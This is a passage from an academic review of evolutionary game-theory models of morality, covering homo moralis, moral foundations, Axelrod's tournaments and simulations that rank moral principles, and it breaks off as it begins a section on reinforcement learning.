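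The results depend heavily on whether agents can see each other's preferences. Suppose two people fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first gets (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*². Two selfish fishers each choose an effort of 4 and get 16. Now suppose a few spiteful fishers enter, who try to maximize their own payoff minus half of the other's. A selfish fisher who sees that a partner is spiteful expects the partner to fish heavily and leave less to catch, so he cuts his effort to 3.87. The spiteful fisher chooses 4.52 and gets 16.02, slightly more than selfish fishers get when paired with each other, so spiteful fishers become more common.

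In this game, the stable weight on the other person's payoff is −0.2. When everyone has this weight, each gets about 15.6, so selection has left them all worse off. Few people would conclude that spite is right for fishers. If each person's effort instead made the other's more productive to the same degree, the stable weight would be +1/3. Alger gives the general rule for visible types who differ only in this weight. Spite is stable where more effort by one agent lowers the return on the other's effort, and altruism is stable where it raises that return.

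Spite helps a fisher in the lake game only because the other fisher sees it and cuts back. If types are hidden, selfish fishers still choose 4, and a rare spiteful fisher chooses 4.5 and gets 15.75, less than the 16 that selfish fishers get. Several economists have proved versions of the general result that, when types are hidden and matching is random, selfishness is stable against every type that would act differently.

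### Hidden types and like meeting like

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, keep types hidden but let agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance. They measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that an entrant's partner is another entrant when entrants are very rare. Under random matching, σ is 0.

In the working-paper version of *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculate the index σ for several kinds of relationship. For full siblings who each take after one parent at random, σ is 1/2, because a child of a rare type almost always has just one parent of that type, and a sibling has an even chance of taking after the same parent. For half-siblings, σ is 1/4. If each child copies a parent only 80% of the time and otherwise copies a random adult, σ for full siblings falls to 0.32. For business partners who learned their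 values at school, σ is the share of graduates who go into business with a former schoolmate.

The theorem is about *homo moralis*, the universaliser who gives weight κ to what it would get if the other agent acted as it does. A population of universalisers with κ = σ is stable against every type that would act differently. A type with a single equilibrium action that such universalisers would not choose is unstable. The argument is short:

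1. Nearly everyone takes action *x*, and a few entrants take action *z*.
2. An entrant meets another entrant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so its average material payoff is (1 − σ) π(*z*, *x*) + σ π(*z*, *z*).
3. A universaliser with κ = σ maximises this same expression when it chooses its own action.
4. If the residents are such universalisers, *x* already gives the expression its highest value, which is π(*x*, *x*), the residents' own payoff. Entrants who do anything else earn less.

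In the public good game from the previous section, each of two people gets the sum of both contributions minus half the square of their own. A universaliser contributes 1 + κ. Among siblings, the stable universalisers have κ = 0.5, so they contribute 1.5 each and get 1.875. A rare selfish entrant contributes 1. It gets 2 when its sibling is a universaliser and 1.5 when its sibling is also selfish, for an average of 1.75. An entrant with κ = 1 contributes 2 and also averages 1.75, so selection works against too much morality as well as too little. In the soldiers' dilemma, universalisers cooperate once κ exceeds one half, so selection supports cooperation only where σ exceeds one half, and full siblings are exactly at that threshold.

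The proof assumes a large population whose members meet in pairs to play a symmetric game. Agents don't know their partner's type, but they know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it. Payoffs vary continuously with actions, and the universalisers have a single best reply to each of their own equilibrium actions. The instability claim also requires that, for any action, an entrant committed to it could appear. Alger and Weibull take σ as given. Avataneo and colleagues report that Jonathan Newton criticised this assumption, showing that the result may fail if σ can evolve.

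The stable κ depends on who meets whom, but not on the game. The same person could therefore be highly moral towards relatives and selfish in an anonymous market. In the lake example, matching was random, and the stable preference depended instead on how one person's effort affected the other's returns.

### Universalisers against altruists

No type is stable against entrants who act exactly as it does, because both earn the same payoff. An altruist with α = 1/2 also contributes 1.5 to the public good, so if this were the only game played among siblings, selection could not separate altruists from universalisers.

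Alger uses the stag hunt to distinguish universalisers from altruists. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter. Universalisers with κ = 1/2 always hunt stag. Altruists with α = 1/2 may also hunt stag, but they may all hunt hare instead, because hunting stag alone helps nobody. If they all hunt hare and σ is 1/2, entrants who always hunt stag meet another stag hunter half the time and average 1.5, while the altruists get 1.

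Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, deny that universalisers generally beat altruists. They point to a loophole in the definition of stability, which requires residents to earn more than entrants in every equilibrium. If a game has no equilibrium, residents automatically count as stable, although nobody's behaviour or payoff is defined. This can happen when agents cannot randomise or take different roles. For example, if only the larger of two efforts counts, it is wasteful for both people to work hard, but the definition considers only equilibria in which agents of the same type act alike.

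Akdeniz and colleagues try two ways of letting universalisers randomise or take different roles. Under the first, universalisers can act quite differently from altruists, but where they do, other types can displace them, and altruists win in direct competition. Under the second, no type can displace universalisers, but every equilibrium among them is also an equilibrium among altruists. Universalisers keep the advantage they had in the stag hunt, where altruists can get stuck in an additional, worse equilibrium. The size of this advantage depends on how often altruists would get stuck, which can't be determined from a definition of stability. An earlier paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020), also gives a counterexample to the original theorem and a repair.

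### Five moral foundations as five functions

Both sides of this dispute expect selection to produce one kind of moral agent. According to moral foundations theory, by contrast, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed from questionnaires, moral judgement rests on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and people differ in how much weight they give to each. Some researchers find only two independent dimensions in the data, an individualising one (care and fairness) and a binding one (the other three).

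Avataneo and colleagues ask whether selection could produce such variety. In their model, agents meet at random, see each other's preferences and play a symmetric game with two actions. If Π is the matrix of fitness payoffs and *m* is the moral principle that adds rewards to it, the agent acts on the sum:

*P* = Π + *m*(Π)

The principle may reward one reply to each of the other agent's actions. The reward is *x* if the other agent cooperates and *y* if it defects. Selection depends only on Π. In the soldiers' dilemma, Care and Fairness give the following preferences.

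| Own action, other's action | Fitness Π | Π + Care | Π + Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 2 | 2 + *x* | 2 + *x* |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | *y* | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *y* |

Two of the definitions, Loyalty and Sanctity, use the jointly best action, the one that gives the highest fitness if both agents take it. In the dilemma, this action is cooperating. A variant of the button game also helps show how the principles differ. Each agent gets 10 if both push and 6 if neither does. If only one pushes, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 1.

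| Principle | Reply it rewards | In the dilemma, to a cooperator and to a defector | In the button game, to one who pushes and to one who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | The one that leaves the other best off | Cooperate, cooperate | Push, hold back |
| Fairness | The one with the most equal payoffs | Cooperate, defect | Push, hold back |
| Loyalty | The one that helps the other most if the other takes the jointly best action, and hurts it most otherwise | Cooperate, defect | Push, push |
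| Authority | The one that puts the agent furthest ahead of the other | Defect, defect | Hold back, hold back |
| Sanctity | The jointly best action, whatever the other does | Cooperate, cooperate | Push, push |

Some of these definitions are strained. Avataneo and colleagues define Authority as a wish to come out ahead, which involves no respect or deference. They define Loyalty as kindness towards those who behave well, without reference to an in-group. They define Sanctity as selflessness, reasoning that rules of purity may have begun as protection against infecting others. They acknowledge that such a simple game can't represent a hierarchy or a group.

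Their first theorem is that the five principles are distinct, meaning that for every pair there is some game in which the two lead to different stable behaviour. Several of the principles still coincide in any single game, as Care and Sanctity do in the dilemma.

The second is that, in almost every game, the five together can produce almost all stable preferences. This is not trivial, because there are other preferences that none of the five can produce. It holds because a stable preference must let agents who share it reach the outcome with the highest total fitness. In almost every game that has a stable preference, that outcome is mutual cooperation. Only two patterns of reward achieve this. One always rewards cooperation, and the other rewards cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector.

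According to the third theorem, Fairness and Sanctity are together enough to produce both patterns, and so are Care and Loyalty. The table shows this for two games, in both of which each pair contains one unconditional and one conditional principle. Care and Fairness would not be enough, because both are conditional in the button game. Each sufficient pair has one individualising and one binding foundation, which fits the two-dimensional reading of the questionnaires. The theorem also implies that almost every game has at least two stable principles, so people with different principles can coexist. In the dilemma, however, they all cooperate with each other and differ only in their reasons and in how they would treat outsiders.

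The fourth theorem shows that a planner needs only one stable principle, either Fairness or Loyalty, to achieve every possible gain in total fitness. The other principles fail in the hawk-dove game. Fighting a hawk leaves an agent worse off than backing down, but if everyone backs down, a hawk takes the prize every time. A stable principle must therefore make agents fight back even though doing so leaves them worse off. Fairness and Loyalty reward fighting back, while Care and Sanctity reward backing down.

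The last theorem concerns what Avataneo and colleagues call moral overdrive, in which the rewards in *m* are so large that fitness no longer affects an agent's choices. Each of the five principles can survive in this form in some game, but never in a game where it improves total fitness over selfish play.

In the dilemma, the reward *x* for cooperating with a cooperator must exactly equal 1, the gain from defecting. With a smaller reward, residents would defect on each other. With a larger one, an entrant who sometimes defects can earn more than residents do. Suppose *x* is 2, *y* is 0, and an entrant cooperates only 60% of the time. Residents value cooperating with this entrant at 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and defecting at 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so they cooperate. The entrant averages 2.4, while residents get 2 from each other. If *x* were exactly 1, residents would defect, and the entrant would average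 only 0.4. A reward slightly above 1 lets in only entrants who defect very rarely and gain very little, but the theorem still requires moral feeling to match the stakes of each game.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that everyone can see everyone else's principles. Avataneo and colleagues cite some evidence for it. In one experiment, people who had talked with a stranger for 10 to 30 minutes predicted more accurately whether that stranger would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. But suppose agents sometimes fail to see each other's preferences. If each agent fails independently, no preference is stable in either the prisoner's dilemma or hawk-dove, the only two kinds of game in which a moral principle can improve on the best equilibrium of selfish agents. If both agents always succeed or fail together, the prisoner's dilemma still has stable preferences, but hawk-dove does not.

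### A test with survey data

Avataneo and colleagues also test the theory on countries. They model life in less market-oriented countries as a prisoner's dilemma between neighbours, such as two ranchers with straying cattle, and life in more market-oriented countries as a game in which neither agent's action affects the other's payoff. Care can survive in the prisoner's dilemma but has no role in the market game, where nobody can help anyone else. Sanctity can be arbitrarily strong in the market game, where it agrees with self-interest, but not in the prisoner's dilemma. The theory therefore predicts more Sanctity and less Care among people in more market-oriented countries.

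The World Values Survey, which covers people's beliefs in many countries, shows this pattern, but it has no questions about the five foundations. For Care, the test uses answers about whether it is important to help people living nearby. For Sanctity, it uses an index of how far people rank values such as democracy and free speech above low prices and law and order. Few people would call that sanctity, and many defenders of traditional purity rules would probably score low on it. The result is also only a correlation between countries, and richer countries may be both more market-oriented and more inclined to put free speech above low prices, even if moral evolution plays no part.

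### Why one model leaves one principle and the other several

The two models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about visibility and matching.

| | Random matching | Like tends to meet like |
|---|---|---|
| **Types hidden** | Selfishness | Universalising with κ = σ |
| **Types visible** | Spite, selfishness or altruism, depending on the game; in games with two actions, several of the five foundations | Altruism with a weight below, at or above σ, depending on the game |

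When types are visible, residents can cooperate with each other and punish an entrant as soon as they meet one. Many principles make agents do this, and selection does not favour any one of them. When types are hidden, residents treat everyone alike, so they can keep entrants out only by already doing what would be best for a rare entrant, which depends on σ. Sanctity is the foundation closest to universalising. It survives in the dilemma whether types are visible or hidden, provided σ is high enough, but it fails in hawk-dove when types are visible.

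Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Alger and Weibull require residents to earn strictly more than entrants, so they exclude entrants who behave the same way as residents. Avataneo and colleagues require only that residents earn no less, and they treat two principles as distinct even when both produce the same behaviour. By that standard, altruists and universalisers could also coexist in the public goods game. Alger and Weibull's claim that one principle stands out applies across all the games their theorem covers, and is much weaker for any single game.

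Whether a principle is stable depends on the game and on which entrants are possible. In the lake game with visible types, selfishness is stable if entrants can only be selfish or altruistic, but not if they can also be spiteful. Early work on the evolution of altruism restricted the weight a player puts on the other's payoff to between 0 and 1, and later work removed this restriction.

Small changes to the game can also affect which moral rules survive. *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity* (Perret, Krellner and Han, 2021) studies agents who help others according to their reputations. A moral rule determines which acts earn a good reputation, and each agent keeps its own opinion of everyone else. The paper compares all possible rules of this kind and finds that many are stable when agents never make mistakes, but none is stable when they do.

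### Whether the models explain morality

Some philosophers doubt that evolutionary models explain morality at all. They mainly criticize work that Brian Skyrms began in the 1990s, which models strategies instead of preferences. In one of these models, two agents divide a cake of 10 units by each demanding 3, 5 or 7. Both get what they demand if the demands total at most 10, and nothing otherwise. Agents gradually switch to whatever earns more than average, and from most starting points the whole population ends up demanding 5. Skyrms presented results like this as a step towards explaining the origin of justice.

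Volkov sets out the objections. Justin D'Arms asked what such a model explains, since bees also act in ways that benefit others. He objected that, as an account of human morality, it leaves out guilt and indignation, and even implies that they are unnecessary, because agents in the model stop making greedy demands once they see that these earn less. Philip Kitcher similarly wanted an account of the concepts and attitudes that people build on top of cooperation. He and Arnon Levy also questioned whether the models resemble the conditions in which morality began.

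Eckhart Arnold and J. McKenzie Alexander went further and doubted that any such model could succeed. Alexander, who had built many of these models, concluded that however much psychology a modeller adds, one can still read the agents as merely acting *as if* they were punishing wrongdoers, whereas the model needs to explain why people really punish.

Volkov replies by choosing a definition of morality that a model can represent. On this view, moral concepts are essentially tied to emotions, and an emotion is a mechanism that responds to a certain kind of event by pushing a person towards a certain kind of action. For example, mistreatment triggers anger, which makes a person want to correct the offender.

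As a demonstration, Volkov simulated 200 agents who play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Some agents can get angry. They lose extra payoff when cheated, and may then give up some payoff to punish the cheat, which gives them satisfaction. Agents can change their action, and less often their type, after comparing payoffs with their neighbours. With some settings, the simulation ended in a stable mixture of both types, and all the agents cooperated. With others, all the agents could get angry, but some still defected. Volkov defines morality by what influences agents, not by what they do, so only the second population counts as fully moral.

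This answers the complaint that nobody has said what the models are about, and it shows that a model can separate a motive from an act. It answers Alexander less well. Volkov admits that the model of anger is very crude and that no such model captures what anger feels like, but argues that the "as if" reading will become less natural as models grow more complex. The scoring is also a problem, because the payoffs that agents compare when they change type seem to include the satisfaction of revenge. If so, the angry type may spread partly because the modeller counted its pleasure as success. The indirect approach separates moral from material payoffs to avoid this.

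Alger and Weibull's agents, and those of Avataneo and colleagues, already have motives distinct from their actions, so D'Arms's objection applies to them less directly. A version of it still applies because selection can distinguish motives only through the behaviour they produce, and in the dilemma "Care" and "Sanctity" label the same matrix. Alger answers that preferences also guide people in situations they have never met before. Two agents who behave identically in every game that shaped them may act differently in a new one, as the altruists and universalisers of the public goods game could in a stag hunt. Such a difference would make a claim about motives testable, but it wouldn't show that either motive is moral.

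## Simulations that rank moral theories against each other

A simulation can pair dozens of rules in every possible combination and add up their scores, whereas a proof about selection usually covers a few types of agent. The political scientist Robert Axelrod established this approach around 1980, when he invited game theorists to submit programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that each program in his first tournament played 200 rounds against every other, and that Axelrod ran the contest five times. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other program's previous action. It also won a second tournament, for which Axelrod invited new entries after publishing the first results. Tit for Tat can never outscore the program it is playing. With the soldiers' payoffs, it gets 199 points in 200 rounds against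 a program that always defects, which gets 202. But it gets 400 against a copy of itself, while two programs that always defect get only 200 each against each other.

Researchers have since repeated Axelrod's tournament in many forms, once with blue jays as the players, according to *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016). For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), researchers got the surviving Fortran programs running again. Tit for Tat won again, and it was hard to beat while the original entries made up most of the field. But that field especially favoured it, so part of its success came from the particular opponents people had submitted.

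Axelrod's programs were strategies that he did not tie to any ethical theory, as Lasquety-Reyes points out in *Computer Simulations of Ethics* (2023). Mascaro et al. did make that link in *Evolving Ethics* (2010). They simulated agents that eat, reproduce and pass on traits, then compared the population's total health with and without a given kind of act. Suicide and abortion raised the total only in extreme conditions, such as a drought, and rape never did. However, they chose the health effects of each act themselves. A rape took at least 70 units of health from the victim and gave the attacker 5, so the result for rape was largely built into the simulation. They also scored every simulation by act utilitarianism, which they thought was the only ethical theory a simulation could measure. Lasquety-Reyes disagrees, but even if they were right, the simulations could not test utilitarianism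 because it was the standard used to score them.

### Choosing a principle along with an action

In most models, the modeller fixes an agent's principle before play begins. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann object that this leaves out moral agency, because on a Kantian view people act morally only if they choose to. In their framework, an agent chooses both a principle for judging outcomes and an action. It picks the pair with the highest moral payoff, given what it expects the other agent to do.

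Suppose each of the two soldiers can be selfish or purely empathic, which means counting only the other's payoff. Each then has four pairs to choose from, with these moral payoffs:

| Principle and action | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish, cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Selfish, defect** | 3 | 1 |
| **Empathic, cooperate** | 2 | 3 |
| **Empathic, defect** | 0 | 1 |

A soldier's best reply to cooperation is to defect selfishly, and the best reply to defection is to cooperate out of empathy. In two of the equilibria, one soldier therefore flees selfishly while the other stays because of empathy. Both value this outcome at 3. The one who stays gets a material payoff of 0 but values the other's unhurt escape.

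There is also a symmetric equilibrium in which both soldiers randomise. If the other cooperates with probability *q*, empathic cooperation is worth 2*q* + 3(1 − *q*) and selfish defection is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is two thirds. The general formula for the probability of cooperation is

(*T* − *P*) / ((*T* − *P*) + (*T* − *R*))

where *T* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation and *P* for mutual defection. With the soldiers' numbers this is 2/(2 + 1). The result always lies between one half and 1, and it rises with the reward for mutual cooperation and falls with the temptation to defect. In the soldiers' case, each gets an average material payoff of 5/3, compared with 1 if both were always selfish and 2 if both were always empathic.

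The formula does not include the payoff for cooperating alone. If staying at the mortar alone were worth −100 instead of 0, the soldiers would still stay two thirds of the time, because a selfish soldier never stays and an empathic one ignores his own losses. Real people are unlikely to be so indifferent to the risk.

These agents also do the opposite of Tit for Tat. They exploit anyone they expect to cooperate and give way to anyone they expect to defect, because each agent adopts whichever principle gives its situation the higher value. A selfish soldier facing a deserter can get 1 at best, but he can get 3 by becoming empathic and being glad for the deserter. This looks more like finding a standard by which things have gone well than like making a moral choice. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann see the randomising as inner conflict, and suggest that it explains how someone with a stable character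 might give money to a beggar one day and not the next.

Their other example is a public goods game in which agents choose between selfishness and universalising. Suppose four people hold 10 points each and must contribute all or nothing, and the contributions are doubled and shared equally. A universaliser values contributing at 20, whatever the others do. A selfish agent keeps 10 points and gets 5 more for each of the other three who contributes. If each contributes with probability *p*, the two options have equal value when 20 = 10 + 15*p*, so *p* is again two thirds. In larger groups the probability falls, but never below one half.

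Gouri Suresh and Studtmann compared the dilemma formula with three published sets of experiments and found correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between predicted and observed cooperation. This support is modest because two of the sets contain only four comparable games each, and the predicted rates can be wrong even when the correlation is high. The participants were also typically anonymous, while the model assumes people who know and care about each other.

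### What a point of empathy is worth

An agent can choose between principles only if their moral payoffs are on a common scale. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann show how much the scale matters by comparing a utilitarian who maximises the average payoff with one who maximises the total. The two always agree about what to do when the number of people is fixed, but they can act differently if each can also choose to be selfish. In the soldiers' dilemma, selfish defection is worth 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Cooperation is worth 2 or 1.5 by the average, and agents who use the average cooperate only a third of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. By the total, cooperation is worth 4 or 3, which is more than selfish defection in either case, so agents who use the total always cooperate.

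As a remedy, Gouri Suresh and Studtmann suggest stating every principle's payoffs per person, which rules out the total. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that a point for someone else, valued empathically, should count as much as a point for oneself, valued selfishly. Suppose empathic payoffs are multiplied by a weight λ. In the symmetric equilibrium, the soldiers then cooperate with probability

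(3λ − 1) / (2 + λ)

as long as λ is between 1/3 and 1.5. At a weight of 1 they cooperate 67% of the time, at one half only 20%, and from 1.5 upwards always.

Gouri Suresh and Studtmann's model contains a weight like the altruism weight α or the degree of morality κ in older models, but fixes its value at 1. They count the lack of an adjustable parameter as an advantage. They argue that the older models also need a common scale, and that comparing two principles within one mind is easier to justify than comparing Ann's pleasure in apples with Bob's. Both points are fair, but researchers can estimate α or κ from what people do, whereas the weight of 1 is a convention set in advance.

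### Thirty-one principles in random games

Studtmann and colleagues used this framework to compare moral theories. They started with five base principles: selfishness, average utilitarianism, empathy, maximin and full universalising (κ = 1), which they call Kantian deontology. They then formed every combination of two or more. An agent with a combined principle chooses among its component principles in each game, as the soldiers chose between selfishness and empathy. This gave 31 principles and 961 pairings, and each pairing played 100,000 random games.

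Studtmann and colleagues' results come from an August 2024 draft marked "Preliminary and Incomplete" and not for citation or circulation. It has nevertheless been on the public archive PhilArchive since March 2025, with no other version listed. The draft has some inconsistencies. For example, the abstract gives the number of theories as 32, but the tables contain 31.

The table shows how well each principle does when both agents follow it. The scores are percentages of the highest average payoff that any pair of agents could achieve across these games.

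| Principle followed by both agents | Score |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism + universalising | 94.5% |
| Maximin + universalising | 90.2% |
| Selfishness + utilitarianism + universalising | 88.9% |
| Selfishness + universalising | 86.0% |
| Selfishness + utilitarianism | 73.6% |
| Universalising alone | 72.7% |
| Utilitarianism alone | 72.7% |
| Selfishness alone | 60.5% |
| Empathy alone | 60.5% |
| Maximin alone | 49.6% |

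Selfishness and empathy tie because two empathic agents look after each other as well as two selfish agents look after themselves. Adding maximin to another principle rarely changes much, but maximin combined with universalising does very well. Every combination that includes universalising scores at least 84%, and everything without it scores below 75%. Studtmann and colleagues infer that universalising has a special power to improve other principles, though they have no formal explanation for it.

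Two of Regan's button games suggest one. In the first, both agents get 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 otherwise. In the second, both get 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The table gives the average payoffs if all equilibria are equally likely, as the simulation assumes.

| | Best to act alike | Best to act differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarianism** | 6.58 | 3.73 |
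| **Universalising** | 10 | 3 |
| **Utilitarianism + universalising** | 10 | 3.73 |

In the first game, utilitarians can get stuck in a bad equilibrium with a payoff of 6, or 3.75 if they randomise. In the second game, utilitarians usually divide the roles, but universalisers cannot. Agents who can use either principle escape the bad equilibrium in the first game and divide the roles in the second. They fall short of the maximum payoff only when they randomise in games that reward players for acting differently from each other.

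*Heteronomy v. Autonomy* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2024), a companion draft, compares choosing between two principles with following a fixed blend of them. Over the same kind of random games, a fixed half-and-half blend of utilitarianism and universalising scores 81%, while agents who choose between the two score 96%. For selfishness and universalising, the best fixed blend has a κ of about 0.62 and scores 79%, compared with 86% for choosing. (The percentages differ slightly from those in the other draft.) The fixed blend does better in the soldiers' dilemma, though, where agents with a κ of 0.62 always cooperate and get 2 each, while agents who choose between selfishness and universalising average 1.5.

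### Checking one score by hand

The 72.7% for universalisers can be checked without a simulation. A universaliser considers only the two outcomes in which both agents do the same thing, and picks the better one. The payoffs are random numbers between −1 and 1, and the larger of two such numbers averages 1/3, so two universalisers earn an average of 1/3 each.

The best possible average payoff in a game is the largest of three numbers. Two are the payoffs when both agents act alike, and the third is the mean of their payoffs when they act differently. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that all three are below *x*:

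*F*(*x*) = (1 + *x*)²/4 × (1 + *x*)²/2, for *x* below 0

*F*(*x*) = (1 + *x*)²/4 × (1 − (1 − *x*)²/2), for *x* above 0

In each line, the first factor is the probability that both of the "alike" payoffs are below *x*, and the second is the probability that the mean is. The average of the largest number equals 1 minus the area under *F* from −1 to 1. That area is 1/40 to the left of zero and 31/60 to the right, or 13/24 in total, which leaves 11/24. The universalisers' score is then

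(1/3) ÷ (11/24) = 8/11 = 72.7%

which matches the simulation.

### Adding selfish agents

Moral agents also meet people who do not share their principle, so Studtmann and colleagues paired each principle with selfishness. They asked what share of a population could follow the principle if agents met at random and switched to whichever of the two gave the higher payoff. The table gives average material payoffs and the resulting shares.

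| Principle | With its own kind | With a selfish agent | Selfish partner gets | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness + universalising | 0.394 | 0.343 | 0.439 | 60% |
| Selfishness + utilitarianism + universalising | 0.407 | 0.330 | 0.481 | 44% |
| Utilitarianism + universalising | 0.433 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 37% |
| Maximin + universalising | 0.413 | 0.315 | 0.478 | 37% |
| Universalising | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 25% |
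| Utilitarianism | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.420 | 0% |

Two selfish agents get 0.278 each. A principle can enter a selfish population only if its followers earn more than that against selfish agents. Only eight principles meet this condition, and all of them include universalising. Five are the principles in the table with a positive share, and the other three each add maximin to one of those five without changing its share.

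The winner, selfishness with universalising, has a 60% share because its followers and selfish agents earn the same at about that point. When followers are rare, they earn 0.3431 against selfish agents, who earn 0.2779 against each other, so followers have an advantage of 0.0652. If nearly everyone followed the principle, a selfish agent would earn 0.4387 and followers 0.3944, a disadvantage of 0.0443 for followers. Earnings are therefore equal at a share of 0.0652/(0.0652 + 0.0443), or about 60%. The same calculation confirms the other shares to within a percentage point, except that the 44% for the three-part principle should be about 41%.

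Selfish agents earn more than their moral partners in every pairing with these principles, but the principles survive because selfish agents do badly with each other. In the first button game, two selfish agents average 6.58, for the same reason as two utilitarians. A universaliser always pushes, so a selfish partner pushes too and both get 10.

Being able to choose selfishness helps an agent in games such as hawk-dove. With a prize of 20 and an injury penalty of 40, a pure universaliser always backs down and scores nothing against a selfish opponent. An agent who can choose between selfishness and universalising averages 9.4 against the same opponent, more than the 8.3 that two selfish agents average against each other.

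Studtmann and colleagues call this combination "the realist's champion", and their own payoffs further support it. If a few followers of any other principle entered the population of 60% followers and 40% selfish agents, none would earn more than the residents. The combination also displaces the combined principle of utilitarianism with universalising. Its followers earn 0.484 among agents with that principle, while those agents earn 0.433 with each other. Its followers keep their advantage as they spread, but the average payoff falls to 0.394.

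But the 60% measures how well a principle resists conversion to selfishness, not how well its followers do among selfish people. If half the population is always selfish, followers of utilitarianism with universalising average 0.374, slightly more than the 0.369 for selfishness with universalising. They also benefit their selfish neighbours more, so the whole population averages 0.381 instead of 0.364. Selfishness with universalising is better for its followers only when more than about 58% of the population is selfish. In the contest for shares, benefiting selfish agents counts against a principle because it makes selfishness more attractive.

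### Changing the assumptions

These rankings depend heavily on the assumption that all equilibria are equally likely. The table shows what happens to three of the scores if both agents follow the same principle but settle on an equilibrium in a different way.

| How agents settle on an equilibrium | Universalising | Utilitarianism | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equilibria equally likely | 72.7% | 72.7% | 94.5% |
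| All equally likely, but agents never randomise | 72.7% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Always the best equilibrium | 72.7% | 100% | 100% |

A universaliser's choice doesn't depend on what it expects others to do, so its score never changes. If utilitarians never randomise, they fall short of the maximum only in games like the first button game, where they pick the worse of two equilibria half the time. This lowers their average score by 1/16, from a possible 22/48 to 19/48. If they always find the best equilibrium, they reach the maximum in every game, because the best pattern of behaviour always satisfies act utilitarianism, as Regan proved.

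The tie between universalising and utilitarianism, which Studtmann and colleagues find intriguing, disappears once agents can coordinate even moderately well. With perfect coordination, universalising adds nothing to utilitarianism, and pure universalisers would lose their place among selfish agents, who would no longer need anyone to lead them out of bad equilibria. People can often talk, follow precedents or copy their neighbours, so treating every equilibrium as equally likely probably understates how well they coordinate. But assuming perfect coordination would overstate it, because people can get stuck in bad conventions.

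Studtmann and colleagues consider agents who combine utilitarianism and universalising but never randomise, and use these agents' perfect score as the 100% benchmark. They admit that the restriction is artificial. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* (Studtmann 2025) applies the same rule to dividing gains and derives a solution that satisfies Nash's four axioms, including contraction, as well as strong monotonicity. No rule that always picks an achievable division can satisfy all five. Studtmann's solution sometimes picks a division that is not achievable, and he treats it as an ideal for practical rules to approach.

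The mix of games matters just as much. Four random payoffs have 24 equally likely orders, and two of these make a prisoner's dilemma, so the game most writers on morality start from makes up one twelfth of the games in the contest. Studtmann and colleagues drew payoffs from a uniform distribution because they had no information about which games people face, and they plan to try other distributions.

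Changing the mix of games can eliminate the principle the realist favours and make the worst one win. Suppose every game is the soldiers' dilemma. Against a selfish partner, who always defects, an agent that can choose between selfishness and universalising values selfish defection at 1 and universalising cooperation at 2. It therefore cooperates and gets 0, while two selfish agents get 1 each. All eight principles that could enter a selfish population with the earlier mix of games make the same choice, so none could enter this one. Maximin agents, who came last when everyone followed the same principle, defect against selfish agents and get 1. With each other they average about 1.44, so they would spread until no selfish agents were left.

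This example, like the simulation, assumes that each agent knows the other's principle, since the two play an equilibrium of the game that their principles jointly create. Studtmann and colleagues find it remarkable that eight principles can enter a selfish population under random matching, without help from kinship, reputation or punishment. But selfishness is stable under random matching when agents can't tell which principles others hold. The ability to recognise principles therefore partly replaces those other mechanisms.

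The scale used to compare principles can also change how the theories rank. In the soldiers' dilemma, agents who choose between selfishness and average utilitarianism earn 1.44 each, less than the 1.5 earned with selfishness and universalising. If they use total utilitarianism instead of average, they always cooperate and earn 2 each.

All the games in the simulation are symmetric, because full universalising requires a definition of what counts as doing the same thing. Alger and Weibull handle asymmetric games by having agents imagine being in either role. Studtmann and colleagues reject this solution because they think it brings consequentialist reasoning into a principle that should have none. Their position is consistent, but it means the simulation can't compare the theories in cases where people have different options, as parents and children or employers and workers do. For example,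 if only one agent chooses between payoffs of (10, 0) and (4, 4), the simulation's universalisers have no answer, although utilitarians do.

The last assumption is that the average material payoff is the right score. Suppose two agents get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 12 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Universalisers both cooperate. Agents who combine utilitarianism and universalising have two equilibria in which one agent gets 12 and the other gets nothing, because the average of 6 is higher than the 5 from mutual cooperation. These agents score higher than universalisers on the average payoff, but lower on the payoff of the worse-off agent.

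## Agents that learn under moral rewards and rules

The agents in those simulations work out an equilibrium before they act. In reinforcement learning, an agent starts without knowing what its actions lead to, tries them, and repeats the ones that bring high rewards. In a repeated dilemma, it sees its partner's last move, cooperates or defects, and receives a reward. For each situation and action, it keeps an estimate of the total reward to come, which it corrects after every round:

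new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Here η is the learning rate and γ, slightly below 1, is the weight on future rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes acts at random to learn about the other actions. Its partner is learning too, so an action that brought high rewards early on may stop doing so, and the pair may never settle on an equilibrium.

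### Moral rewards for pairs of agents

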